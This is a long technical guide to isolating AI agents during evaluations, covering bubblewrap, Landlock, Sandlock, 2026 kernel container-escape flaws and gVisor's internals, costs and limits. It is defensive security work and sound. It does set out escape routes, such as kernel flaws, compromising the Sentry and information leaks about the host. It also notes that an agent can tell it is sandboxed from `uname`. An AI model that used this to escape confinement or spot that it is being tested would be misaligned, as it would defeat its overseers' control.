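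The programs around runc can also have security flaws. In June 2026, Google Cloud reported five in containerd, the program that manages containers on GKE machines. Most arose because containerd used data from images or saved containers without checking it, and the worst let someone with permission to create pods take over the host. Google released fixed versions and advised customers to restrict that permission in the meantime. An agent shouldn't have that permission, but it might get it from a Kubernetes credential left in its container.

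A flaw in Docker's file-copying command could also let a malicious container create or overwrite files on the host, according to NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*. A harness that uses the command to copy results out of a container would be exposed without the updates Docker released.

### Restricting a process without a container

Some tools apply the same kernel features directly to a program, without an image or a daemon. Bubblewrap, for example, creates namespaces and builds a file tree from parts of the host's. This command runs a test with read access to the system's programs and write access to one directory:

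```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --bind ./task /work --chdir /work \
      --unshare-all --die-with-parent \
      python3 test.py
```

The sandbox contains only the files the command mounts, so the user's home directory is absent. `--unshare-all` also gives the test a network namespace with no outside connection. Bubblewrap drops capabilities and sets `no_new_privs`, but it sets no cgroup limits. It installs a seccomp filter only if the user supplies one.

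On Linux, Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime uses bubblewrap. It removes the program's direct network connection and sends permitted traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. It also uses a seccomp filter to stop the program from opening new Unix sockets, which it could use to reach services on the same machine.

Landlock takes another approach. It is a Linux security module, like AppArmor, but an ordinary process can use it to restrict itself without an administrator's help. The process creates a set of rules in three steps:

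1. It lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading, writing and executing files.
2. It grants some of that access for particular directories, for example reading under `/usr` and writing under `/work`.
3. It applies the rules to itself, after setting `no_new_privs`.

From then on, the kernel refuses any listed kind of access unless a rule grants it. The process can add restrictions but not remove them, and its children inherit them. The process doesn't get a separate file tree, as it would in a mount namespace, but it can see the other files in directory listings only if a rule allows listing.

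Unlike a seccomp filter, Landlock can restrict access to particular files, and it avoids the race over file paths because the kernel checks the rules after it has found the file. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports and some communication between processes. But Landlock doesn't apply to files opened before the rules took effect, and it can't yet control some actions, such as changing a file's permissions. Its network rules cover port numbers, not addresses, so a process allowed to connect to port 443 can reach any server on that port.

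These tools are common in coding agents on developers' own machines. Cursor, a code editor, combines Landlock and seccomp on Linux. According to shayon.dev, this led to about 40% fewer interruptions than asking the user to approve every command. The main concern there is a careless agent reading a private key or deleting the wrong files, rather than attacking the kernel.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that combines the same features but requires neither root nor cgroups. Landlock enforces rules that are fixed in advance, such as which directories a command may write to, and a seccomp filter blocks other unwanted system calls. If a decision depends on information available only at runtime, such as which address the program contacts, the filter pauses the call and passes the decision to a supervisor process.

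To start a command, Sandlock creates a child process, which applies the Landlock rules and then the filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready before it starts the untrusted program. For network calls, the supervisor makes the connection itself, which avoids the race that affects simple approval. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the call. It also refuses to run on kernels that lack the Landlock features it needs, which in practice means it requires Linux 6.12 or later.

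Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on one six-core workstation:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 24% fewer than without a sandbox |
| Network round trip, with the supervisor handling each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no supervisor) |

Faster startup matters if every command gets a new sandbox. Most evaluations start one container per sample and reuse it, so saving a quarter of a second would make little difference to a run that lasts minutes. The extra 35 microseconds per message is also negligible for calls to a remote model.

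Sandlock's limits are weaker than those of cgroups. Its supervisor counts the memory addresses a program requests instead of the memory it uses, so a program that reserves a lot of space in advance may reach the limit early. The supervisor also doesn't count some memory growth. Wang and Zheng say cgroups still protect better against programs that try to exhaust the kernel's memory.

Wang and Zheng's ten tests of Sandlock's rules all succeeded, but they tested whether it allowed and refused the right actions, not whether it could withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop, and recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other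 on a shared benchmark, so it's hard to say how Sandlock compares with other designs.

### The kernel that every sample shares

An evaluator can get every setting right, install every runc update and keep the daemon out of reach, and the agent's permitted system calls still run in the host's kernel. Several flaws in 2026 showed how serious that exposure is:

| Flaw | Affected part of Linux | Consequence |
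|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (April) | Cryptographic interface | Root access and container escape |
| Dirty Frag and Fragnesia (May) | Networking | Root access on the host from a container |
| Bad Epoll (July) | epoll, which lets a program wait for many events at once | Root access |
| SCTPhantom (August) | SCTP, a network protocol | Root access and container escape |

The fix in each case is a kernel update on the host. Rebuilding the sample's image doesn't help because an image doesn't contain the kernel it runs on, as Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains.

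The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* listed nine vulnerabilities by early July. All nine had patches and public proof-of-concept code, and attackers were already using two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll. Krčmář's *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* describes GhostLock, another kernel flaw that allows container escape and root access. SCTPhantom had been in Linux for about 18 years, since version 2.6.25, according to Antipov's *18 лет в ядре Linux* (2026).

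Good settings still helped with some of these vulnerabilities. Google Cloud found that the default seccomp filter blocked one of the two routes to Dirty Frag, except in containers with `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. Bad Epoll is harder to filter out because web servers and many Python and JavaScript programs depend on epoll, so an evaluator can't block those calls without breaking the tasks.

Updates can also arrive after the attacks. UCLA's *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) reports that kernel developers committed a patch for Copy Fail on 1 April, the flaw became public on 29 April, and working exploit code appeared within a day. Google listed fixed GKE versions on 4 May. Google took longer with the next two flaws, listing fixed versions of its own operating system for Dirty Frag 44 days after its first bulletin and fixed Ubuntu versions for Fragnesia after 63 days.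 During such a gap, an evaluator has to rely on partial protections or stop running untrusted code on the affected machines.

Even when each sample runs its own kernel in a virtual machine, the host's kernel still runs that machine and usually carries its network traffic. The Wisconsin tracker includes Januscape, a July flaw that allowed escapes to the host. It was in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In October, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported PwnEscape, a flaw in the host's networking code with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It let a virtual machine read the host's memory, and the researcher who found it says attackers can also use it to change kernel memory. Linux developers merged a fix on 14 October, but some distributions hadn't yet released it.

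Google Cloud advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, because breakouts are "very common". It recommends GKE Sandbox, which runs pods on gVisor. Google lists GKE Sandbox as unaffected in all five kernel bulletins it published between 30 April and 14 May 2026, including those on Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia.

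## How gVisor handles a system call

A program in a gVisor sandbox makes its system calls to a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary process. The Sentry reimplements Linux in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It has its own code for files, memory, networking, processes and signals, and according to the gVisor project it never passes a call through to the host. A program therefore can't use a Linux feature that the Sentry doesn't implement.

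The Sentry still depends on the host for memory, processor time, and data from real files and networks, and it makes its own system calls to get them. An agent can cause many of these calls but can't choose the exact arguments that the host's kernel receives, which matters because attacks on kernel flaws often rely on carefully chosen ones.

Unlike a seccomp filter, the Sentry can check file paths. It works from its own copy of each path, which avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use race.

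### The processes in a sandbox

With gVisor, Docker or Kubernetes starts runsc instead of runc. The runsc program contains all of gVisor's parts and starts a Sentry for each sandbox and a Gofer for each container. The Gofer is a helper process that gives the Sentry access to the container's files. gVisor's network stack, netstack, is part of the Sentry.

The closer a process is to the untrusted program, the less privilege it has. runsc normally needs root to set up the sandbox's network, but it restarts itself and drops its privileges before any untrusted code runs. The Gofer can access the container's files but not the host's network. The Sentry, which handles the program's requests directly, is the most restricted.

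The Gofer dates from gVisor's use inside Google, where some programs needed files from remote systems that required credentials. The Sentry couldn't hold these credentials safely, because it shares an execution context with the untrusted program and might be taken over by an attacker, so a separate process held them (gVisor, 2023). When Google released gVisor as open-source software, runsc kept the same arrangement for local files.

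### Four calls and what reaches the host

| The program's call | Host call that may follow | Process that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| `getpid` | None | None |
| `read` from a pipe | `futex`, if a thread has to wait | Sentry |
| `openat`, with directfs off | `openat` | Gofer |
| `openat`, with directfs on (the default) | `openat` | Sentry |
| `send` | `sendmmsg`, to write packets | Sentry |

The table covers only the work of answering each system call. Intercepting the call may also involve the host's kernel, depending on the method gVisor uses.

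`getpid` returns the caller's process number. The Sentry handles the call by looking up the caller in its own table of the sandbox's processes. The host's kernel has no entries for these processes, so `top` on the host doesn't list them. An evaluator who monitors ordinary containers by running `ps` on the host therefore needs another method for gVisor, such as its built-in monitoring, which can stream a sandbox's actions to an outside program.

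Suppose the agent runs `cat notes.txt | wc -w` to count the words in a file. `cat` writes the text to a pipe, which exists only in the Sentry's memory, and `wc` reads from it. If the pipe already contains text when `wc` calls `read`, the Sentry copies the text to `wc` without making a host system call. If the pipe is empty, `wc` has to wait. The Sentry or its Go runtime may then call the host's `futex`, which lets one thread sleep until another wakes it. The host kernel handles the waiting but never receives a request to read a pipe.

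Most of the system calls a Sentry makes to the host are `futex` calls, which make threads wait or wake them. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, counted the host calls that one Sentry made while Postgres ran a benchmark. Of about 1.55 million calls, 56% were `futex` and 10% were `sendmmsg`. Only 836 were `openat`, although a database works with files constantly.

#### Opening a file

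If the evaluator has turned directfs off, Python opens `notes.txt` like this:

1. Python calls `openat`, and the Sentry receives the call.
2. The Sentry sends a request to the Gofer over a socket, in a format called LISAFS.
3. The Gofer calls `openat` on the host. The Gofer has its own mount namespace, in which the container's files are the whole file tree.
4. The Gofer sends the resulting file descriptor to the Sentry.
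5. The Sentry adds the file to the list of files Python has open and returns a number from that list, such as 3.

When Python then calls `read` on descriptor 3, the Sentry can use the descriptor it received to read the host's file without involving the Gofer again.

Sending a request to another process for every file operation is slow, so since 2023 gVisor has used directfs by default. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer sends the Sentry a file descriptor for the root directory of each mount. The Sentry then opens files itself by calling `openat` relative to one of those descriptors.

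Directfs requires a looser seccomp filter for the Sentry. The filter used to block `openat` and similar calls, but with directfs it has to allow them. It can still require the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the call fail if the file is a symbolic link. But seccomp filters can't read paths, so Linux's file-system isolation has to keep `..` from leading out of the container's files. The Gofer does this by detaching the mounts from the host's tree, and the Sentry's own root directory is empty.

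The Sentry also needs capabilities that override file permissions, so that it can do everything the Gofer could. gVisor's developers acknowledge that they depend less on the filter and more on Linux's file-system isolation. An attacker who has taken over the Sentry therefore has more host code to attack. gVisor's *Security Model* still states as a principle that the Sentry can't open new files, though elsewhere it makes an exception for directfs, which applies to most users because directfs is the default.

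Some projects turn directfs off. Dangerzone, which converts suspicious documents into safe ones, did so because it doesn't need high performance, according to its *Commit graph* (2024). Its developers briefly reversed the change because it failed on Linux systems with a certain security setting, then restored it. An evaluator could reasonably turn directfs off for tests of hostile agents, using runsc's option `--directfs=false`. The slower file access would be a bigger problem for tasks that compile large programs.

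Many file operations don't need `openat` on the host. By default, gVisor puts a writable layer, managed by the Sentry, over the container's root file system. If the agent creates a file there and opens it again, the Sentry already has the contents. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, an evaluator can also supply the image in EROFS, a read-only format. The Sentry then maps the whole image into memory and reads files from it without file calls to the host. If the sandbox has no other files from the host, it doesn't need a Gofer.

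#### Sending a packet

Suppose a program in the sandbox has a connection to a web server and calls `send`. The socket it uses exists only in the Sentry. Netstack divides the data into packets, adds the addresses and other headers, and tracks which packets the server has acknowledged. The Sentry then writes the packets to a virtual network device that Docker or Kubernetes created for the container, using a host socket that runsc opened during setup. The host's kernel forwards the packets as it would for any container, so the host's firewall rules still apply.

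If the program sends data to another program in the same sandbox through the loopback device, the packets never leave the Sentry.

Gudger (2020), in *gVisor Networking Security*, reported that gVisor needs no more than three kinds of host system call to read and write packets, while Linux supports more than 150 options for common types of socket. The host's networking code was then about 1.1 million lines long, several times the size of gVisor, and a program in the sandbox can't call most of it. If an agent asked for an `AF_ALG` socket, the entry point for the Copy Fail flaw, the request would stop at the Sentry, which normally can't create new sockets on the host.

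gVisor also has a passthrough mode, `--network=host`, in which the Sentry uses the host's network stack instead of its own. Despite the name, the Sentry still interprets every call. But its filter has to allow 15 more host calls in this mode, by Gudger's count, including some that create sockets. Passthrough mode can be faster, but Gudger notes that it supports fewer networking features than netstack, because some depend on host calls that the developers consider unsafe. It would therefore be a poor first response to a task that fails under gVisor.

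Netstack can also cap a sandbox's outgoing traffic, which cgroups v2 can't do, through a setting described in gVisor's *Networking*. A rate of 12,500,000 bytes per second, for example, limits a sample's uploads to 100 megabits per second, apart from short bursts. The setting doesn't limit downloads, so it wouldn't prevent samples from slowing each other's package installations.

### How Systrap intercepts a call

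The sandboxed program runs directly on the processor, so gVisor needs a component, called the platform, to return control to the Sentry whenever the program makes a system call. According to *Platform Portability* (Lewis and Pratt, 2020), a platform has to create separate memory for each program, run the program there, and return control to the Sentry at system calls and page faults. A page fault occurs when a program uses a memory address that isn't ready for use. gVisor currently supports two platforms, Systrap and KVM.

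Systrap, the default, uses seccomp's `TRAP` verdict, which skips a call and sends the thread a signal. Each program runs in a child process of the Sentry. Before the program starts, Systrap gives the process a filter that traps all of the program's system calls, a signal handler, and some memory that it shares with the Sentry. When Python then calls `getpid`, the following happens:

1. The processor switches to the host's kernel, which runs the filter and gets the verdict `TRAP`.
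2. The kernel saves the state of the thread, including the system call number and arguments, in the shared memory. It then starts the signal handler.
3. The handler notifies the Sentry through the shared memory.
4. The Sentry reads the saved state, finds the process number and writes it where Python expects the result.
5. The handler finishes, and the kernel restores the thread from the saved state. Python continues with its answer, as if Linux had provided it.

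gVisor's *The systrap platform* explains that page faults and other exceptions take the same route, each with its own signal.

The signal handler runs in the same process as the untrusted program, so gVisor's developers have to assume that the program can tamper with it. Isolation doesn't depend on the handler, because the filter would trap the program's system calls even if the program tried to avoid the handler.

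Delivering a signal for every call takes time, and on x86 processors Systrap can often avoid it. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains that programs commonly make a system call with a 5-byte instruction that loads the call's number, followed by a 2-byte instruction that makes the call. A jump instruction fits exactly into those 7 bytes. After the first signal from such a place in the program, gVisor can replace the two instructions with a jump to code that notifies the Sentry directly. Later calls from that place skip both the filter and the signal. The filter remains active for any call that gVisor hasn't replaced. When Bogomolov wrote, this shortcut wasn't available on ARM processors.

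### How KVM intercepts a call

The KVM platform uses modern processors' hardware support for virtual machines, which provides a guest mode and a host mode. Each mode has a privileged level for a kernel and an unprivileged level for programs. The sandboxed program runs at the unprivileged level of guest mode.

Michael Pratt, a gVisor developer, explained the sequence in *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform ?* (2018), a mailing-list thread:

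1. The program makes a system call. The processor switches to the privileged level of guest mode, where the Sentry receives the call, much as Linux would on an ordinary machine.
2. The Sentry handles the call. For `getpid`, it returns the answer and the program continues. The host's kernel has done nothing.
3. If the Sentry needs a host call, it executes an instruction that makes the processor leave guest mode.
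4. The Sentry continues in host mode as an ordinary process and makes the call.
5. When the program has to run again, the Sentry uses KVM to return to guest mode.

The Sentry can continue running after each switch because its memory has the same layout in both modes. It switches only when it has to, so it may handle several requests before switching. Unlike a conventional virtual machine, the sandbox has no virtual disk or network card and no copy of Linux to boot. To access files or the network, the Sentry makes ordinary system calls to the host.

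Leaving guest mode is slow. Corbet (2022), in *Direct host system calls from KVM*, reports that Andrei Vagin, who works on gVisor, proposed a change to Linux that would let the Sentry make host calls without leaving guest mode. A call took about 1.0 microseconds this way, compared with 2.1 when every call left guest mode. Kernel developers objected to the hole this would make in the isolation between guests and the host, and one of them, Sean Christopherson, called it "mildly terrifying". Vagin also mentioned that Google's own version of Linux contains a KVM-like component built for gVisor. Google's internal experience with gVisor may therefore not apply fully to evaluators who run it on standard Linux.

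### Choosing a platform

gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines, where it generally performs best. Systrap is usually faster when the host is itself a virtual machine, because using virtualization hardware inside a virtual machine adds overhead. Some cloud providers don't allow that at all. Since many evaluators rent virtual machines, the default will often be the right choice.

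The two platforms also expose different parts of the host's kernel. Systrap relies on seccomp, signals and ordinary process creation, and uses `ptrace`, Linux's debugging interface, to prepare new threads. The KVM platform relies on Linux's KVM subsystem, which it controls through `ioctl` requests. gVisor's *package kvm* lists requests that create a virtual machine, add a virtual processor, assign memory and start execution. A flaw in KVM, such as Januscape in July 2026, is therefore a potential concern for the KVM platform but not for Systrap. However, an agent under gVisor has less control over the virtual machine than someone who runs their own kernel in it, because the agent's programs stay at the unprivileged level.

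A third platform, ptrace, was the default until Systrap replaced it in mid-2023. It intercepted calls through the debugging interface of the same name and was much slower. The gVisor project no longer supports it and plans to remove it. New installations have no reason to use it, but older documentation can make the choice confusing. The *Platform Guide* still describes ptrace, the *Security Model* discusses "platforms that use ptrace", and Lewis and Pratt's article presents ptrace and KVM as the only options, apart from a note the project added later.

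### How the developers limit flaws in the Sentry

The agent can send any request to the Sentry, so a flaw in the Sentry's code could let an attacker take over the Sentry. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the flaws that attackers exploit in Linux, a kernel written mostly in C. A Go program normally can't write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already released.

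Go has exceptions to these protections, and the project's coding rules restrict them:

- A package called `unsafe` lets Go code handle memory directly. Only files whose names end in `unsafe.go` may import it, so reviewers know where to look for this code.
- The Sentry may not use CGo, the feature that lets Go programs call code in C.
- The core of the Sentry may not generally import code from outside the project.
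- The developers implement only features that are in common use, and leave out specialised interfaces to particular devices and file systems.

The developers also fuzz the Sentry continuously, using an automated tool that feeds it many unusual inputs to find crashes. They investigate crashes from real use as well.

None of this prevents logic errors, such as a check that comes too late or tests the wrong file. runc is also written largely in Go, and the three flaws disclosed in it in November 2025 were logic errors. gVisor's developers plan for the possibility that an attacker will take over the Sentry.

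### Confining the Sentry

An attacker who controls the Sentry can make system calls directly to the host's kernel. The second layer of gVisor's design limits what those calls can do, mainly through kernel features that ordinary containers also use. The Sentry installs a seccomp filter on itself during startup. It runs as an unprivileged user with few capabilities, in its own user namespace and in a mount namespace with no files.

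The filter can be strict because gVisor's developers also wrote the program it restricts, whereas Docker's default profile has to suit whatever software an agent runs. In 2019, the gVisor project reported that the Sentry implemented 237 system calls for programs but could make only 53 on the host, or 68 with networking. The 15 extra calls are probably those of passthrough mode, since Gudger gives the same number for that mode. These counts predate directfs and Systrap, so they show the scale of the reduction rather than its current size.

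The filter also restricts the arguments of calls it allows. For example, `fcntl` can perform many operations on an open file, but the rule that Perot shows allows the Sentry only three. If the Sentry makes a forbidden call, the kernel kills the sandbox. This should never happen in normal operation, so an attempt suggests a serious bug or an attack.

The system calls a program can make to the Sentry are separate from those the Sentry can make to the host. A sandboxed program can call `execve` to start another program and `connect` to reach a server because the Sentry implements both calls itself. The Sentry's filter normally stops it from making either call to the host.

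runsc chooses the filter according to the sandbox's settings. Directfs, passthrough networking and GPU support each require a looser one. GPUs are also an exception to the idea that the host never receives a program's requests, because gVisor relays operations for the GPU to the driver in the host's kernel, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* says. The Sentry still intercepts these requests and its filter limits which types it can send, but the driver has to process commands that the agent's code prepared.

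The Gofer has its own filter. According to gVisor's *package filter* (2025), this filter is meant to prevent prohibited system calls if an attacker takes over the Gofer.

With gVisor, the features that restrict an ordinary container therefore have different jobs:

| Mechanism | With runc | With gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Give the agent's programs their own view of the host | Keep the host's files and privileges away from the Sentry, while the Sentry provides the view that programs get |
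| Cgroups | Limit the agent's programs | Limit the agent's programs and the Sentry |
| Seccomp | Refuses dangerous calls from a program that nobody knows in advance | Limits the Sentry to the calls it needs, and with Systrap also intercepts the program's calls |

Cgroups change least, because gVisor leaves resource limits to the host, so the evaluator still has to set them.

The Sentry implements its own versions of namespaces and seccomp for programs inside the sandbox that need them. For example, a web browser can install a seccomp filter on itself, and the Sentry runs it with its own BPF interpreter. If an agent creates a user namespace, it gains access to more of the Sentry's code instead of more of the host kernel's. This removes much of the objection to letting untrusted programs create user namespaces, although a flaw in the Sentry's version could still help an attacker take over the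 Sentry.

According to gVisor's developers, an attacker who wants to escape has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. This holds for attacks that begin with a system call, but the agent's program also runs directly on the processor and can repeatedly trigger the host code that intercepts its system calls and page faults. An attacker who found a flaw in that code, or in the processor, might not need to exploit the Sentry first.

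## What gVisor costs and where its protection ends

gVisor slows a program down when the program makes a system call, but hardly at all while it computes, because its own instructions run directly on the processor. Suppose gVisor adds 2 microseconds to each call. A program that makes 1,000 calls per second would take 0.2% longer, while one that makes 200,000 would take 40% longer. The actual cost per call depends on the platform, the machine and the kind of call.

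### Performance by type of work

| Type of work | What gVisor adds | Likely slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, such as fitting a statistical model | Almost nothing | Small |
| Frequent, short system calls | The time to intercept each call | Large |
| Opening and changing many files, as a compiler does | Work in the Sentry, and often a host call | Moderate to large |
| Network services that do little else | Work in netstack for each packet | Large |
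| Starting a sandbox | Starting the Sentry, but no guest kernel to boot | A fraction of a second |

gVisor's *Production guide* warns that databases and load balancers will slow down, and contrasts them with programs limited by the speed of the processor. On the project's mailing list, *Questions about gVisor's performance* names networking and file access as the largest sources of overhead and Redis as one of the worst cases. Redis is an in-memory database that typically reads a short request from a socket, looks up a value and sends it back, so it does little except the work that gVisor slows down. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, small Redis operations have a large overhead, while operations that do more work per request, such as returning part of a long list, have less.

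Many of the published numbers are too old to use. Edera, which offers a competing sandbox, cites a 2019 USENIX study that found system calls were 2 to 11 times slower with gVisor than without it, but Systrap became the default four years later. gVisor's *Performance Guide* is also out of date. Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, couldn't match its figures with a disk benchmark that read and wrote random 4 KB blocks of a 512 MB file. Zach Koopmans replied for the project that the guide was about six years old, predated Systrap and needed a refresh.

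Systrap has since made interception faster, and directfs and the Sentry's writable layer have sped up file access. None of these changes how netstack handles packets, so a network service gains mainly from the faster interception. The `getpid` test that Bogomolov used to present Systrap measures only interception time, because `getpid` itself takes almost no time. It doesn't show how fast a task that mostly uses files or the network will run.

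Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* has more recent figures for start-up and memory. It compares gVisor with the microVMs Google also offers on its Kubernetes service. These microVMs use Kata Containers to run containers in virtual machines and Cloud Hypervisor to run the virtual machines.

| | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Less than 200 ms | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Overhead for each pod | Varies with use, with low base memory | A quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory |
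| Needs virtualization inside a virtual machine | No | Yes |
| Linux features | Some system calls | The full kernel |
| GPUs | Certain models | None |

Google doesn't specify the hardware behind these figures. With 64 samples running at once, the microVMs' fixed overhead would total 16 processors and about 8 GiB of memory, which is half the processors on a 32-processor machine. gVisor's overhead depends on what the samples are doing, so idle samples add little. Google recommends microVMs for programs that make a very large number of quick system calls, such as small reads and writes.

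In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared the security of five sandbox products on one physical server with a six-core AMD processor, 64 GiB of memory and Linux 6.8. They didn't measure speed, but they counted calls to the host's kernel. Over 100 runs of a short Python script that imported two data-science packages, the Sentry made about 13,000 host calls per run, compared with about 9,100 for a runc container. Even a few lines of Python can therefore involve thousands of system calls. The counts don't translate directly into time, because some calls finish almost at once and others wait.

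The most useful thing for an evaluator to measure is how long each task's reference solution takes under runc and under runsc, on the same host and with the same limits. If a test suite takes 90 seconds under gVisor instead of 60, an agent with a fixed deadline can run it fewer times, but the evaluator can lengthen the deadline. A task that scores the speed of the agent's code should use the same runtime and gVisor version in every run.

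### When a task needs a feature gVisor lacks

A program can use only the Linux features that the Sentry implements, so an evaluation task can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the Sentry returned `ENOSYS`, the error for a call that doesn't exist, for three calls:

- `io_uring_setup`, which starts the io_uring interface
- `userfaultfd`, which lets a program handle its own page faults
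- `quotactl`, which manages disk quotas

The first of these rarely distinguishes gVisor from an ordinary container, because Docker's default filter also refuses io_uring.

gVisor also limits device access. The gVisor sandbox in the same tests had only 15 entries in `/dev`, and the Sentry recognised 3 of the 10 `ioctl` requests tested. A task that needs a particular device or loads a kernel module requires another kind of sandbox. On Google's service, gVisor pods can't use the `privileged` option.

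Some failures come from configuration. By default, GKE Sandbox prevents containers from opening raw sockets, so network tools such as `ping` and `tcpdump` may not work. The evaluator can allow raw sockets by adding the `NET_RAW` capability on a standard cluster, but not on an Autopilot cluster.

Small differences from Linux are harder to notice than a missing system call. A file in `/proc` may be absent, or the file system may behave slightly differently. The extra time per call can also expose a race condition in the task's software that rarely appears on Linux. The project aims to match Linux even in its bugs, but gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* acknowledges that a difference in how gVisor handles reads and writes could make a database store invalid data. An evaluator might then see a wrong answer and no error message.

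gVisor's blog describes the problem of checking tens of thousands of cases, including software-engineering tasks, too many to inspect by hand. The first question it asks about a failure is whether the same task also fails under runc. An evaluator can find out before testing any model:

1. Run the task's reference solution several times under runc and under runsc, with the same image and limits.
2. If it fails under both, look for a fault in the task, its image or its limits.
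3. If it always fails under runsc but passes under runc, look for a missing or different feature. The message "Function not implemented" usually indicates `ENOSYS`.
4. If it fails only sometimes under runsc, look for a race condition or a deadline that is too short.
5. Repeat the comparison after upgrading gVisor.

An agent may use tools that the reference solution doesn't, so it's also worth searching the logs of failed samples for "Function not implemented". An evaluator who removes incompatible tasks from the benchmark should list them with the published score, because the remaining set may be easier or harder than the original.

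### What a program can learn about its host

A program can easily tell that it is running under gVisor. In an example from Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, the command `uname -r`, which prints the kernel version, returns `4.19.0-gvisor` in a pod whose host runs Linux 6.12. This doesn't prove to an agent that it is in a test, since companies also run ordinary services on gVisor. But it is a problem for an evaluator who wants the environment to look like a typical server.

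Andronchik and Lokhmakov also used 28 checks to see whether each sandbox revealed facts about its host. gVisor revealed two facts, the host's total memory and its hardware's product name, which can identify the cloud provider. Two of the microVM products revealed none and the third revealed one. The runc product revealed ten, including disk serial numbers, but it ran its containers with the `privileged` option.

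The memory result may depend on the settings. The researchers used each product's defaults, but the gVisor containers in AOS-Bench reported the memory limit their operators had set. An evaluator can check this by reading `/proc/meminfo` inside a sandbox that has a memory limit.

### Testing the two-layer claim

According to gVisor's security policy, escaping the sandbox "usually requires chaining multiple exploits", one for the Sentry and at least one for the Linux restrictions around it. The record of published flaws is broadly consistent with this. Andronchik and Lokhmakov collected the flaws that received a CVE number, a public identifier, between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026:

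| Software | Published flaws | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | Two revealed information about the host, and one gave extra privileges inside the sandbox |
| runc | 4 | All four could let a container affect the host, one of them only in a limited way |
| Firecracker | 2 | Both could let an attacker affect the host |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | One could lead to an escape, and one exposed host data |
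| libkrun, a library for microVMs | 0 | None published |

The two information leaks came from weak random numbers in gVisor's network code. One of them could reveal a machine's local address and an identifier that lasted until the next restart. Neither let an attacker run code on the host, but both could let information cross the boundary without an exploit for each layer, so the two-layer claim applies to taking over the host, not to every kind of leak.

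The only gVisor escape in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's full record dates from 2018, when the seccomp filter, which is gVisor's outer layer, failed to block a call for renaming host files. They found that the Sentry's current filter allows 84 host calls, up from at most 68 in 2019.

In their tests, they also found the Sentry less confined than the project describes. At default settings, user 0 in the Sentry's process mapped to user 0 on the host, so they concluded that the Sentry ran as the host's root user, although with few capabilities. They suggest that runsc's `--rootless` option could change this, but didn't test whether sandboxes still worked with it. They found that runsc discards the AppArmor profile that Docker passes to it. An evaluator who adds a strict profile to a gVisor container may therefore believe that it protects the host when it has no effect on the Sentry.

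A low number of published flaws is weak evidence of security. By default, the gVisor project doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws whose effects stay within one sandbox. It also tends to fix flaws before announcing them. For four flaws since 2023, the fixed version came out between 165 and 458 days before the CVE. Evaluators who regularly install new releases get these fixes early. Those who upgrade only after a security announcement can remain exposed for more than a year while the fix is visible to anyone who reads gVisor's public source code.

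### What fuzzing has found

gVisor has a public dashboard for its continuous fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no evidence in public records that fuzzing had discovered any of the three recent flaws in their table. This doesn't mean that the fuzzing is ineffective, because developers may fix what it finds before anyone requests a CVE number.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *G-Fuzz*, built a fuzzer that concentrates on a chosen piece of gVisor's code. It works in three steps:

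1. It finds which functions can lead to the target and calculates how close each part of them is to it.
2. It infers which system calls are likely to reach the target, and uses those calls more often.
3. It switches between trying inputs that get closer to the target and inputs that explore new code, changing whenever one approach stops making progress.

In the researchers' tests, G-Fuzz outperformed Syzkaller, a widely used kernel fuzzer, on 58 of 59 targets. They also found seven new flaws by running it on a customised version of gVisor at Ant Group, a financial technology company. They say the consequences include crashes of the sandbox and the service inside it and, possibly, an attacker gaining privileges through a race condition.

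Their results also show that a fuzzer finding no bugs is weak evidence that none exist. The team selected 30 known gVisor bugs that they had confirmed they could trigger. Across three fuzzers, with 20 attempts each, only 11 appeared within 72 hours. Fuzzers can therefore miss known bugs during days of targeted searching, and they can probably miss unknown ones too. The study used versions of gVisor from before Systrap, so it doesn't cover the current interception code.

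### Side channels in the processor

A side channel reveals information through effects such as timing rather than a permitted read. Programs that share a processor core also share some of its internal state, and one program can sometimes infer what another is doing by measuring how that state affects its own speed. The Sentry can't prevent this by checking system calls, because the attack may consist of ordinary computation that makes none.

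Many processors run two threads on each core at the same time, which makes sharing them more dangerous. For gVisor pods, Google's service uses a Linux feature called core scheduling, which lets only mutually trusted threads share a core. On Intel machines, the service also turns off the second thread by default, which reduces processing power. An evaluator who runs gVisor elsewhere would have to check for similar protection.

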